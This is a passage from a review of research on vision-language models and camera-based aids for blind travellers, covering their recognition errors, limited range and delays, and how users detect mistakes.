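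| Model | Closer chair on the left | Closer chair on the right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100%, 99% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-4V | 97%, 81% | 61%, 13% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36%, 47% | 77%, 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77%, 30% | 12%, 12% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 61%, 74% | 50%, 60% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 34%, 94% | 72%, 53% |

In each cell, the first figure belongs to one mirrored pair and the second to the other. Guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4V was biased towards answering "left" and Gemini 1.5 Pro towards "right", so their answers depended partly on side rather than distance. Only GPT-4o was unaffected. Even correct answers were sometimes of little use to a blind person, because the models often identified the closer chair by its colour.

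A user who repeats a question to check the answer may get the same wrong answer again. When asked to count the chairs in eight pictures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right every time on six. On the other two, it counted two chairs instead of three and four instead of five in all 100 attempts.

Small changes in a scene could also make the best model fail. Li and colleagues told the models that belongings on a seat or its table meant the seat was taken, then asked whether a picture contained a vacant seat. GPT-4o was right 95% of the time about a seat with a laptop and a backpack, but only 7% of the time when the backpack hung off the chair and the laptop was in a different position.

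In the last test, which was closer to real guidance, five of the models gave step-by-step directions to an empty chair in 13 classroom and office scenes, some with boxes or bags in the way. Two graduate students from outside the project rated 390 replies per model on whether they led to the right chair, gave a good route and warned of obstacles.

| Model | Destination | Route | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
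| GPT-4o | 81% | 92% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% | 87% | 82% |
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 66% | 67% | 74% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 40% | 38% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 30% | 13% | 64% |

A traveller needs directions that are right about the destination, the route and the obstacles. GPT-4o failed on the destination in 19% of replies, on the route in 8% and on obstacles in 16%, so between 57% and 81% of its replies were right on all three, depending on how often the failures coincided. It was nearly perfect on the two chairs but less reliable at giving complete directions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worst on the chairs but gave the second-best directions. Simple tests of single skills may therefore not predict how well a model guides someone.

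Li and colleagues used still photographs of furnished rooms, which let them change one thing at a time but left out movement, traffic and crowds. Movement can also make described positions wrong. The WanderGuide robot took 4 to 6 seconds to produce a description, depending on its length. At half a metre per second, its speed in an earlier trial, the robot covers 2 to 3 metres in that time. Something that was ahead when the camera took the picture may be beside or behind the user when the description begins.

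Singh, Bhanushali and Luo (2026), in *Assisting the blind to reach daily objects using smart glasses*, tested how poor spatial guidance affects a person who follows it. Participants had to reach a particular object among others, such as a red bottle or an empty chair. They took an average of 53 seconds with glasses that ran an open-vocabulary detector locally and steered them towards the object, and 126 seconds with Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which use Meta's cloud-based model. According to a survey by Zandi and colleagues, transcripts show that part of the gap came from the cloud model giving wrong positions. In one trial, it directed a participant to the wrong side of the room, where they searched for about four minutes.

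The study had five participants, so a single four-minute search strongly affects the result. The two devices differed in purpose as well as accuracy. The local system was built to give, and gave, continuous directions for reaching an object, while Meta AI is a general assistant that describes scenes. The result favours active guidance for this task, but it does not show how much of the 73-second difference came from false statements and how much from silence between statements.

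### Guidance that sounds right

A description has to be both true and useful, and it can be one without the other. Kim and colleagues asked six blind and low-vision people to rate descriptions of street scenes. The descriptions came from GPT-4o mini and four smaller open models, all released in 2023 or 2024, and GPT-4o mini had polished the smaller models' text. Participants found that the descriptions reduced their fear and suggested actions they could take. They preferred a short overview followed by details, with distances in metres or steps, to general warnings such as "watch out for cars". In a second round, they also favoured versions that people had corrected, without knowing who had edited them.

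These ratings measure how helpful a description seems, but a person who cannot see the picture cannot tell when a clear, calm instruction to keep right is wrong. To address this, Kim and colleagues asked 25 sighted people to score a larger set of descriptions for correct directions and distances, hazards and hallucination. They used the preferences and scores to develop an automatic judge of descriptions. However, some of the judge's training scores came from GPT-4o mini, so the judge could miss the same errors as that model. The study therefore gives better evidence of what good guidance should contain than of how often a model's guidance is wrong.

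Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VLAN*, published a test that scores navigation guidance in two ways. They turned videos of real places into three-dimensional scenes, added obstacles such as barriers and branches, and marked whether each route was passable for different users. A low barrier might be a minor detour for a walking robot, a high risk for a blind person and impassable for a wheelchair user. Vision-language models had to write guidance for blind and visually impaired users on 1,931 routes across 100 scenes. Guidance counted as successful only if it gave correct distances in steps and correct clock-face directions, stated the risk, handled blocked routes properly and avoided visual references. A second score measured how closely it resembled reference guidance.

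| Model (released 2024–2025) | Met every requirement | Similarity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 43.6% | 0.77 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 37.5% | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 27.6% | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 26.5% | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 18.3% | 0.72 |
| Molmo2 8B | 13.1% | 0.78 |
| Idefics3 8B | 11.8% | 0.58 |

Molmo2's replies resembled good guidance most closely, but only about one in eight met every requirement. They had the right form and many of the right elements, but usually at least one element was wrong.

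The success rates count a reply as a failure if it uses metres instead of steps, so a failure is not necessarily dangerous. The test also measures how often a model names the right type of obstacle, which isolates recognition better. Qwen3-VL scored highest on this measure, at 45% of routes. On a third of routes, it misnamed the obstacle and still steered a simulated robot to its goal without a collision, so a safe arrival is poor evidence that the model identified the obstacle correctly.

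When Hu and colleagues also tested the models on 30 real routes, Qwen3-VL's average success at written guidance, across blind users, wheelchair users and humanoid robots, fell from 31% to 20%. All seven models are small, with 3 to 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and anyone can download them. They are therefore relevant to aids that run without a connection, but their scores do not show what the largest commercial models can do.

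### Will better models remove these errors?

Kuribayashi and colleagues call the vision-language model the bottleneck of their robot, and suggest that the problem may gradually disappear as developers improve such models. If that is right, makers of navigation aids can simply wait and swap in a better model. The argument needs four premises:

1. General models keep getting better at describing pictures.
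2. The improvement extends to what travellers ask.
3. The errors come from the model and not from the picture.
4. The errors that remain will be too rare or too minor to matter.

There is strong evidence that vision-language models are becoming more accurate. In Li and colleagues' tests, accuracy at counting chairs rose from 58% with GPT-4V (released in September 2023) to 94% with GPT-4o (May 2024). It also rose from 78% to 100% at judging which object was closer, and from 40% to 80% at recognising vacant seats. In a diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, 32% of an older captioning model's descriptions got the top mark for accuracy. In a similar study with GPT-4o, 92% did. The two studies used different marking scales, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but average satisfaction also rose from 2.8 to 4.1 out of 5. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and general models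 have improved considerably since, so the error rates above are not a reliable guide to the best models at the end of 2026.

It is less certain that progress extends to travellers' questions, because results there have been uneven. Qwen3-VL 8B did better than the older Qwen2.5-VL 7B at guiding blind users (44% against 28%) but worse at guiding wheelchair users (9% against 21%). GPT-4o judged the chairs almost perfectly but failed with a rearranged backpack. Still, nothing suggests that such models are incapable of spatial judgement or expressing uncertainty. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose training them on successful conversations between blind people and skilled human assistants, which would target these weaknesses. Progress may well extend to travellers' questions, but rising scores on general picture tests are not enough to show that it has.

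The model causes only some of these errors. The models that Garg and colleagues tested failed on photographs that contained the answer, so a better model could have succeeded. In other cases, the photograph does not show the answer clearly enough, as with 77 of the 626 questions (12%) in the diary study. After an earlier trial, Kuribayashi and colleagues gave their robot a sharper camera and mounted it higher, but four of the five participants still found the descriptions insufficient. The researchers suspect that some pictures did not contain the names people wanted.

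No model can read a title that is outside the frame. A better model could report that the title is out of view and prompt the user to move closer or turn the camera, instead of giving a false answer. Kuribayashi and colleagues also suggest that a model might infer missing details when necessary. This could make descriptions richer, but inferring what the picture does not show can also introduce false details, so the user would need to know which details were inferred.

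The last premise depends on how many questions people ask and what they do with the answers. Suppose a future model gives false answers to 2% of questions instead of 22%, and a traveller asks ten questions on a journey. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false answer falls from 92% to 18%. Someone who makes such a journey every working day would still get a false answer about once a week. Many of these errors would be harmless, such as the wrong colour for a wall, but a wrong platform number would not be.

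Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that the app should be judged against the traveller's alternatives rather than against perfection. Without it, the traveller might ask a passer-by, who can also be mistaken, or go without the information. A model that is wrong once in fifty answers could be a good source by comparison, if the traveller treats it as one source among several. People may not do so if errors become rare. Participants in the diary study rated the app's answers 3.8 out of 5 for trustworthiness even though more than a fifth were false, and they typically gave low ratings after errors they had been able to check.

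## The limits of recognising only what is nearby and in view

Even a model that made no mistakes could describe only what its camera had captured. Recognition range is how far, and in which directions, a system can recognise things early enough to be useful. It depends on time as well as distance, because a walker may pass a sign before the system reports it.

A recogniser's limited range is a separate problem from its errors. Even a perfect recogniser gives users no information about the entrance they want if they are standing with their back to it. A standard test would not record this as a miss, because such tests count only objects in the picture.

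A camera's limited view can mislead users even when the recogniser makes no error. The survey *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a trial of LifeInsight, a wearable camera that answers blind and low-vision people's questions. One participant concluded that a watch was not on the table, but it was outside the camera's view. To prevent this, an app would have to tell the user which part of the table the camera had captured.

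### What limits the range

The first limit is resolution, because a letter twice as far away takes up half the height in the picture. Feng, Ballem and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating OCR Performance for Assistive Technology*, measured the effect on text recognition. They placed a board of signs 1 to 7 metres from a stationary person, then had a sighted volunteer walk 7 metres, either past the board or towards it, at four speeds. A score of 1 means the software read every character correctly.

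| Camera | Diagonal field of view | Standing | Walking, sign straight ahead | Walking, sign starting 30° to one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 15 Pro Max, main | 84° | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| iPhone 15 Pro Max, ultra-wide | 120° | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Ray-Ban Meta glasses, first generation | 99° | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

The ultra-wide camera keeps signs in view at wider angles, but it spreads the same number of pixels over a larger scene. By simple geometry, a letter near the middle of its picture is only about half as tall as in the main camera's. The table shows results for PaddleOCR, a free text reader. Switching to Google's commercial reader improved the glasses' results only slightly, raising their standing score from 0.34 to 0.38.

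The walking scores understate what an app could achieve, because they average every frame of the approach and an app needs only one good frame to read a sign. They also come from one volunteer, with one valid recording per condition. Even so, the average score across the phone's two cameras and all angles fell as walking speed rose, from 0.50 at 0.8 metres per second to 0.17 at 1.8. Walking closer does not always help, since a sign to one side moves towards the edge of the picture and then out of it as the walker approaches.

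Depth sensors, which measure distance, also have a short range. In *PathFinder*, Kuribayashi, Ishihara and colleagues (2023) programmed their robot to discard any sign that a phone's laser sensor measured as more than 6.5 metres away, so that it would pass on only accurate results.

A camera's field of view excludes most of the surroundings. The smart glasses in *Accessing Passersby Proxemic Signals through a Head-Worn Camera* (2021) covered 64 degrees horizontally, less than a fifth of a full circle. They could not detect people approaching from the side or from behind, and blind users' head movements often took a passer-by out of view. Objects also block one another, so a parked van can hide a crossing from a camera on the same pavement, however sharp or wide its picture.

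### Aiming a camera without sight

Blind people usually cannot check the screen to see whether the camera is pointing the right way, and may not know where to point it. In Saha and colleagues' trial of the app Landmark AI, one participant, blind from birth, did not know whether a sighted person would look down to find a table, and asked, "So, does that mean I have to angle the phone down?" Another participant kept forgetting that some signs stick out from buildings.

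Wearing the camera frees the hands but does not guarantee a good view. In *Exploring Object Status Recognition for Recipe Progress Tracking in Non-Visual Cooking* (2025), blind cooks wore cameras on their chests, which often pointed too high or too low. One camera missed the chopping board the whole time the cook was preparing ingredients, and the system was only 40% accurate in that session despite adequate light. The cooks could not easily tell when their cameras were badly aimed.

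A fixed camera is more practical for walking, because the traveller mostly needs to know what lies ahead. Zheng and colleagues hung the phone running InSight from a neck bracket so users did not have to hold or aim it. The blind man who helped design the app had found that Be My AI, which describes photographs, was little help while he was walking because he had to stop and hold up his phone. However, a chest camera does not turn with the head, so users have to turn their whole body to check a side street.

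### The time budget

Every delay uses up some of the range. If a person keeps walking while the system works, the distance left when the result arrives is:

Warning distance = recognition distance − walking speed × delay

The table assumes that the user walks at 1.2 metres per second and that the camera first captures an object 6.5 metres ahead, which is PathFinder's limit for signs. The delay for a photo description is assumed to be 7 to 10 seconds.

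| Method | Delay | Distance walked | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on a phone (NavSight) | 0.07 s | 0.08 m | 6.4 m |
| Detector on a server (InSight) | about 3 s | 3.6 m | 2.9 m |
| Sign reader (PathFinder) | about 5 s | 6.0 m | 0.5 m |
| Photo description, faster case | 7 s | 8.4 m | None: 1.9 m past it |
| Photo description, slower case | 10 s | 12.0 m | None: 5.5 m past it |

The user also needs time to respond. If a spoken warning lasts two seconds and the user takes another second to react and stop, they travel a further 3.6 metres. The detector on the phone still leaves 2.8 metres to spare, but the one on the server is 0.7 metres short. Replacing the spoken warning with a brief tone would save about two seconds and make the server's warning just usable, though the user would learn less about what was ahead.

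Travellers need much earlier warning to change route than to stop. If roadworks block the pavement 10 metres beyond the last crossing, the traveller has to know about them before passing that crossing. The traveller also covers 3.6 metres while hearing the warning and reacting, so the fast detector would have to recognise the works from 13.7 metres away, and a ten-second description would have to start from a picture taken 25.6 metres away. With a range of 6.5 metres, neither can warn the traveller in time to avoid walking back. Faster processing therefore helps people stop in time but does little to help them change route.

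Warnings can also come late even when the model is fast. InSight's phone detector processes 33 frames a second, but by default the app speaks only once every three seconds and names only the nearest object on the user's list. If an obstacle comes into view between announcements, the user may walk up to 3.6 metres before the app speaks again. Users can shorten the interval, but more speech makes it harder to hear traffic and other useful sounds.

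A traveller who stands still to use the camera has to wait for the result but covers no ground in the meantime. Ten seconds is a reasonable wait for reading a door sign, and PathFinder's robot stops before it reads one. However, this works only when the traveller has a reason to stop, and travellers have no reason to stop for an obstacle they don't expect.

### What travellers want to know

A range of a few metres is enough to avoid a barrier post, but choosing a corridor, finding a door round the corner or planning a detour requires knowledge of places not yet visible. In *Beyond the Cane*, Hoogsteen, Szpiro and colleagues (2022) studied which of these kinds of information blind people wanted in central Boston. The 13 participants had no more than light perception, and all but one used a cane.

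In the first experiment, participants did four tasks, such as finding a building's entrance, and could question a sighted experimenter who walked with them. The 12 who completed it asked 302 questions, most often about the route. They asked about poles, steps and stairs only once or twice each. In the second experiment, the experimenter described 20 topics along a route and participants ranked them. The route and the current location ranked above every object except intersections, while poles, trees and fire hydrants ranked low.

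These results suggest that much of the work on obstacle avoidance doesn't address what cane users most want to know. A cane user can find a pole by touch and may want to, because it serves as a landmark. However, the experimenter stepped in when there was danger, so participants had less reason to ask about hazards. The low ranking of poles also doesn't show how much cane users want to know about branches at head height. When Zheng and colleagues surveyed five visually impaired people, descriptions of obstacles and an exact position were among the highest-rated features.

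Nearby objects still matter to people who want to know about the route. Hoogsteen and colleagues compared descriptions of the same kind of object at different distances, and rated usefulness averaged 3.3 out of 5 for nearer objects and 2.7 for farther ones. Objects directly ahead did not score significantly higher than objects off to one side. That comparison was small, but it gives some reason to doubt that a narrow forward view covers everything useful nearby.

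Participants asked few questions, and 80% were closed, such as whether to go left or right. The researchers suggest this may be partly because some participants struggled to ask about things they could not perceive. An app that waits for questions has the same weakness, because users have to suspect that something is there before asking about it.

### Landmark AI and the last few metres

Saha and colleagues found a similar demand for wider knowledge in their survey of last-few-metres problems, in which 15 of the 22 respondents were totally blind. Six people described the most common case, a visit to a doctor's office in a medical centre. Others had trouble in open spaces with few cues, including airports and shopping malls (eight), parks and universities (five) and car parks (five). Seven had resorted to trial and error, and one tried every door when nobody was around to ask.

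Sixteen respondents complained that existing technology was imprecise, either about their position or about details such as the floor number. When asked what information had been missing, nine named the layout of the space, five named signs and four wanted to know where nearby things were in relation to them. A camera can help with signs and nearby things, but it can show only part of a layout from any one spot.

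The researchers then had 13 people with impaired vision try Landmark AI in a two-storey outdoor shopping centre. Six normally used guide dogs, six used canes and one had low vision. Participants used Soundscape, a satellite navigation app, to get near a lift, a table outside a sweet shop and a theatre box office, and then switched to Landmark AI. It had three modes:

- Landmarks announced features such as doors, stairs and lifts as the user panned the phone.
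- Signage sent a photograph to an online text reader and took several seconds to answer.
- Place was meant to find a location from an earlier photograph. A researcher secretly triggered its answers, because the software did not exist.

Participants considered Landmarks the most useful mode because it responded at once. They especially valued its ability to tell doors from windows, since guide dogs sometimes lead their handlers to a large pane of glass. Nine liked Place best, but the mode did not really work, so this shows only that they wanted such a feature. Five found Signage hard to use because they did not know when there was a sign to read or where to point the camera.

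Errors frustrated many participants, and all 13 raised accuracy as a concern. The app reported objects behind shop windows as if the user could walk to them, and poor light or contrast stopped it reading some signs. Participants said they would fall back on their mobility skills when it failed, for example by using a cane to check that a reported table existed. Even when the app named an object correctly, the user could misjudge its direction if the phone was tilted out of line with their body.

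Participants also liked hearing about landmarks before reaching them and were annoyed when the app recognised things only close up. Similarly, five users of NavSight told Wu and colleagues that its range was too short. One wanted updates at 50, 25 and 10 feet (about 15, 8 and 3 metres), but only the last of these distances is within PathFinder's 6.5-metre limit.

Saha and colleagues set a high confidence threshold because they considered false detections more harmful than misses. This trade-off is different for doors than for obstacles. A false detection sends the user searching for a door that isn't there. If the app misses a real door, it may recognise it on the next sweep of the phone, but the user has to point the phone at the door again without knowing it is there.

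The trial shows where people got stuck but not how much the app helped, because the researchers analysed participants' comments and did not report success rates or times. They also built the recogniser for demonstration rather than accuracy, and it is now old. A modern model would make fewer errors, but users would still have to work out when to look for a sign.

### PathFinder: finding the way without a map

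Like WanderGuide, the PathFinder robot works without a stored map. Its user first obtains directions from a passer-by, such as to turn right at the second junction. The robot supplies the information needed to follow them:

1. A laser scanner maps the surroundings as the robot moves, and software looks for corridors leading off.
2. When it finds a junction, the robot stops and announces the available directions. The user chooses one with a button.
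3. A phone on the robot looks for text. If it detects some within 6.5 metres in five successive frames, it announces that there might be a sign.
4. If the user presses a button, the robot stops and spends about five seconds reading the sign.

Seven blind people used PathFinder on two routes, 46 and 166 metres long, and then followed the same routes with a robot that had a complete map of the building. The experimenters repeated the directions on request and stepped in after wrong turns.

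| | PathFinder | Robot with a map |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, 46 m route | 317 s | 63 s |
| Average time, 166 m route | 608 s | 240 s |

One participant struggled with the controls for a long time, which raised the first average, but even the median for the short route was 224 seconds. PathFinder was slower because it stopped at every junction, took time to read signs and left the decisions to the user. Four of the seven participants took at least one wrong turning. Everyone used PathFinder first, with no earlier experience of the routes, but this probably explains little of the difference because the other robot chose the way itself.

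PathFinder detected the turn participants needed at 70 of 75 real junctions. It also announced 33 junctions that did not exist, mostly on a glass bridge, where its laser passed through the walls. None of these false announcements sent anyone the wrong way. In one of the five failures, a crowd in front of the lifts hid a corridor, and the robot found it once the crowd thinned.

Sign reading shows how range and error differ in practice. Participants asked the robot to read a sign 62 times:

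| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Correct and relevant to the route | 27 |
| Correct but irrelevant | 12 |
| No sign found | 13 |
| Wrong | 10 |

Kuribayashi and colleagues explain that in the 13 cases with no result, the sign had left the camera's view by the time the user pressed the button. Losing sight of signs therefore caused more failures than misreading them. A more accurate text reader would have reduced the ten wrong results but not the 13 missing ones. To address the missing results, the robot could have saved the image in which it first detected the text.

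Information can also arrive too early for the user to know where it applies. Two participants heard a sign's directions one or two metres before the junction and immediately pressed the button to turn. The robot had not yet detected the junction, so it turned back the way it had come. One participant recovered quickly, but the other remained confused.

Participants reported more confidence with PathFinder than with their usual cane or dog, but less than with the mapped robot. They judged the cane or dog from memory, because they did not walk the routes with it. All seven valued a function that took them back to the start. PathFinder could do this because it had stored a map of the way it had come, including places no longer in view. It had no map of the corridors ahead, so the passer-by's directions were essential.

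### ObjectFinder: searching for something out of frame

In *ObjectFinder*, Liu, Müller and colleagues (2024) built smart glasses for finding objects whose location the user doesn't know. The user names a target, such as a socket, and turns their head to scan the room. When an open-vocabulary detector finds a match, the glasses make a sound and give the object's distance and clock-face direction. GPT-4 can then describe the surroundings or give directions.

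If the detector finds nothing within 45 seconds, the system treats the target as absent. This conclusion could be wrong, because the user may never have pointed the camera at the object. It would be more accurate to report that the target has not appeared in the areas scanned so far.

Eight legally blind people searched for furniture and smaller objects in an 8-square-metre office and a 16-square-metre living room. They rated the system 4.1 out of 5 for helpfulness. Almost everything in these small rooms was within a few metres, so users had more trouble with where the glasses pointed than with distance. The glasses often did not show the low coffee table in front of the sofa unless the user looked down. "I would have just run into it," one participant said. Two people who used a simpler version in the office did not lower their heads and never learned what was on the desk.

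The target could also leave the camera's view after the system had found it. If the user took a few steps towards a fan, for example, it might move out of view, and the glasses could no longer plan a route to it. The user then had to repeat the earlier instruction, ask for a description to regain their bearings or start the search again.

Three participants found the glasses easier to aim than a phone. But people often scanned by turning only their heads, so "straight ahead" could mean the direction their head or their body was facing. Liu and colleagues therefore had the system first tell users to align their body with their head. The study reports opinions and workload, not how often people found each target. One participant thought searching by touch might be faster in such small rooms.

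### Would better cameras remove the limit?

Better hardware can overcome several causes of short range. A telephoto lens can make more distant signs legible, and multiple cameras can cover every direction. *TouchScribe* (2026), a study of a neck-mounted phone that describes objects as blind people handle them, suggests switching between a wide lens for several objects and a standard lens for one. A navigation aid could similarly use a wide camera to find a sign and a telephoto camera to read it. If the device cannot turn its camera, sounds or vibrations could help the user aim it.

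But a longer range also gives the system more to report. An early version of PathFinder sometimes read out more than six signs at once, which three of its five testers found overwhelming, so the researchers limited it to four signs at a time. Four participants in the Landmark AI trial also wanted less information while walking. A longer range is therefore useful only if the system can select what matters for the journey, which usually requires the user's destination.

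An ordinary camera cannot see through walls or closed doors. Even a perfect all-round camera in a hospital lobby cannot show which third-floor corridor leads to the clinic. That information has to come from a map, a scan made in advance, or a passer-by who knows the way.

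## How users notice errors they cannot see

Sighted people can catch many recognition errors by looking, and people with low vision can often compare an app's output with what they see. People with no useful sight need other evidence, such as the feel of an object or what a passer-by says. Verification means checking an answer against evidence other than the answer itself, while trust means being willing to act on the answer. A traveller may doubt an app's announcement that the number 12 bus is coming but have no way to check it until the driver opens the door. The same traveller may accept the label "door" without thinking, even though they could check it by reaching for the handle.

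Users sometimes doubt correct answers, so doubt alone does not show which answers are wrong. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the United States who regularly used apps that read or describe what a camera captures. All but one were blind, about half of them with some light perception. One participant used Be My AI in a school staff room and heard that there was a vending machine. The participant doubted this, having never come across one in a staff room, but a colleague confirmed it. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026), a study of a tool for reading scientific documents, argues that researchers should consider separately how helpful an answer seems, whether it is correct and how easily the user can check it.

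### Ways of checking, at rest and on the move

The examples in this table come from the interviews by Alharbi and colleagues. The last column covers how each method would work for someone walking.

| Means | Example | While walking |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | The wrapping showed that a "possible ice pop" was corn on the cob | Only within reach of a hand or cane |
| Sound | Shaking a can to tell beans from corn | Immediate, but only for things that make a sound |
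| Prior knowledge | Be My AI listed brands that the user's regular bar did not sell | Immediate on a known route, weak in a new place |
| Second photograph or mode | Seeing AI found nothing in document mode but read the page in short-text mode | Usually means stopping |
| Second app or device | Dialling an extension number that Be My AI had read out, and reaching the wrong office | Means stopping, with a free hand |
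| Another person | Asking a driver what colour a shirt is | Quick if somebody is nearby |

Checks that work at walking pace are mostly limited to things within reach or things the traveller already knows. A cane can confirm that a table is ahead, but not what a sign across the street says. Since a camera adds most where the cane cannot reach, its most useful answers are often the hardest to check. Repeating a question also doubles the delay, so the traveller may be well past the object before they can compare the two answers. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), a study of an audio and touch map, observes that a spoken answer is gone by the time the user can check it with another person, another device or another trip.

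Users can catch errors that sound wrong by drawing on what they already know. Participants told Alharbi and colleagues that they corrected "dot corn" to "dot com" in web addresses without thinking. But when Seeing AI turned "10/01" in a work document, meaning 10 January, into a deadline of 1 October, nothing in the sentence revealed the error. A participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught a wrong measurement only because they knew the subject, since the system had not signalled any doubt. A traveller would reject "platform 45" in a station with twelve platforms but accept platform 5 in place of platform 6. Vision-language models tend to make errors that fit the scene, so users probably catch fewer of them this way.

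Users do not necessarily focus their checks on the information that is most often wrong. Blind users in *Say It My Way* (2026) trusted a conversational app least about where things were, and they checked text less often than locations or descriptions. But in the VisionPal diary study, GPT-4o did worst on text.

### A test of error finding

*Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) combined interviews with a practical task to measure how many errors people notice. Of its 12 participants, aged 32 to 70, three were totally blind, five had some light perception and four were legally blind.

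Interview participants discussed the apps they used regularly, which gave 20 pairings of a person with an app. In nine of these, the person never checked the output, and in six the person reported never meeting an error. Hong and Kacorri note that people cannot report errors they failed to notice, so errors were probably more common than reported. In 16 of the 20 pairings the person cared about misrecognitions, so indifference does not explain the lack of checking. Participants found errors hard to spot in nine pairings and disagreed that they were hard to spot in ten. One said of Seeing AI, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know."

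Each participant received 15 groceries at home, including similar products such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, and heard the full list at the start. They picked an object at random, photographed it with a phone app called URCam and listened to the label. They then judged whether the label was right and said how certain they were. If the app returned "Don't know", they took more pictures until it gave a label, most often turning the object to show another side. After all 15 objects, they repeated the process in a new order.

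URCam's labels were right 76% of the time. The averages for each participant, which add up to slightly less than the 30 trials, were:

| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participant accepted it | 21.8 | 3.7 |
| Participant rejected it | 0.8 | 3.2 |

On average, participants noticed 49% of the errors, though this varied widely between people. Even so, 86% of the labels they accepted were right, so someone who acted only on accepted labels would be wrong about one time in seven instead of one in four.

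Participants' certainty was a poor guide to whether they were right. They were certain or very certain in 90% of the cases where they correctly accepted a label and 84% of those where they wrongly accepted one. Eight of the 12 participants said finding errors was not difficult.

Repeating the task did not noticeably help participants find errors. They found 51% of errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. They decided faster in the second round, in 4.2 seconds instead of 6.8, but were less certain, mainly because the app sometimes gave the same object a different label the second time. The published procedure includes no feedback on each judgement, so participants had little chance to learn from their mistakes. With only 12 participants, the study could also have missed a modest improvement.

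Participants could easily catch some errors by touch, since a carton of broth feels more liquid than a can of diced tomatoes. Touch helped little with cans of the same shape and weight. One participant noticed a mistake only when the app called two cans of sparkling water "apricot", because the participant knew that one was apricot and the other mango. A traveller could catch an error in the same way if an app read "214" on two neighbouring doors.

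The 49% figure does not apply to the street. Participants sat at a table, held every object and knew all the possible answers, which made checking easier than it would be on a pavement. The nearly identical objects made checking harder, because a traveller more often has to tell a door from a window than to tell two similar cans apart. Some of the legally blind participants could also use their remaining sight.

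### Challenging an answer

A conversational app lets users dispute an answer, as they might with a sighted helper. Participants told Alharbi and colleagues that they valued this back-and-forth, which older apps such as Seeing AI did not offer at the time. One participant challenged Be My AI about a wrong extension number and received an apology. When another photographed a nature trail, the app called their white cane a "hiking pole", and it gave the same answer when the user asked whether the object was a hiking pole or a white cane.

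Neither response is good evidence of what the picture shows. A model may apologise simply because the user objected, and the user in the first case already knew the number was wrong from dialling it. A user could test whether a model's retractions are informative by challenging some answers that they know to be right. If the model retracts those too, its retractions don't help the user tell which answers are wrong.

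### Confidence scores and requests for a better picture

An app can also warn users that an answer may be wrong. The simplest way is to give a confidence score, which is useful if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. Developers can test calibration on pictures with known answers, but it may not hold in conditions those pictures did not cover, such as rain or dusk.

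URCam shows how a sensible rule can let errors through. It answered "Don't know" if its top score was below 0.4 or the entropy of its scores was above 2.0. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its confidence over the possible labels, and it is zero when one label has all the confidence. If a can of Diet Coke scored 0.7 as Coca-Cola and 0.3 as Diet Coke, the top score would pass and the entropy would be only 0.88 bits, so the app would announce "Coca-Cola".

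No split between two labels can trigger this rule, because the leading label always has at least 0.5 and the entropy of two options never exceeds 1. The rule can detect when a picture could be many things, but it cannot detect uncertainty between two similar cans, which is also the case where touch helps least. Every wrong label in the study had passed the rule.

Participants interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues disagreed about whether they wanted such scores. One said that hearing "80% accurate" would help them decide whether to find a sighted reader. Another cared only whether the app worked. A third objected that the app has nothing to compare its answer with, because it "is relying on its own measurements". This is true during use, so developers have to check the scores against known answers beforehand.

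*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) identifies a further problem with long descriptions. Even when a model provides a score, one number for a whole paragraph cannot separate a safe statement, such as that the picture shows a bar chart, from a doubtful one, such as the exact height of a bar. Users cannot rely on cautious wording instead. One participant in the study judged a description very reliable because it did not use words like "perhaps", although it was among those with the most factual errors. Spoken directions have the same weakness, since a device can give them in the same confident wording when its estimated position has drifted as when it is correct.

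People who cannot see their photographs have trouble telling a bad photograph from a bad prediction. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that they often blamed their own aim or lighting when a minor answer was wrong. If they blame themselves for the model's mistakes, they will overestimate how reliable it is. A prompt to turn the camera towards a cut-off sign would help them take a better picture and tell them that the first one was at fault.

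Existing prompts give users too little help aiming the camera. Seeing AI announces which edge of a document is visible, but users must work out which way and how far to move the phone. Participants in *Misfitting With AI* preferred the directions they got from Aira, a service whose trained sighted agents tell blind people to move left, right or closer. But a better picture can still produce a wrong answer. In the grocery task, people retook photographs until the app's confidence was high enough for it to name something, and about a quarter of the names were still wrong.

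### Showing where descriptions disagree

Another signal comes from comparing several descriptions of the same picture. Chen and colleagues built a tool that does this automatically and tested it with 15 people, nine of them totally blind and six with some light perception. For each of nine pictures, they ran three models three times each: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each participant saw three pictures in each of these forms:

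- one description
- a list of all nine descriptions
- a merged version, which put the variants into one text ("a marble or glass or wood top") and added a summary of what the models agreed on, disagreed on or mentioned alone.

Participants had up to four minutes per picture to point out claims that were incorrect, speculative or matters of opinion.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged version |
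|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |
| Incorrect or speculative claims rightly flagged, in total | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Claims wrongly flagged as incorrect or speculative, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |

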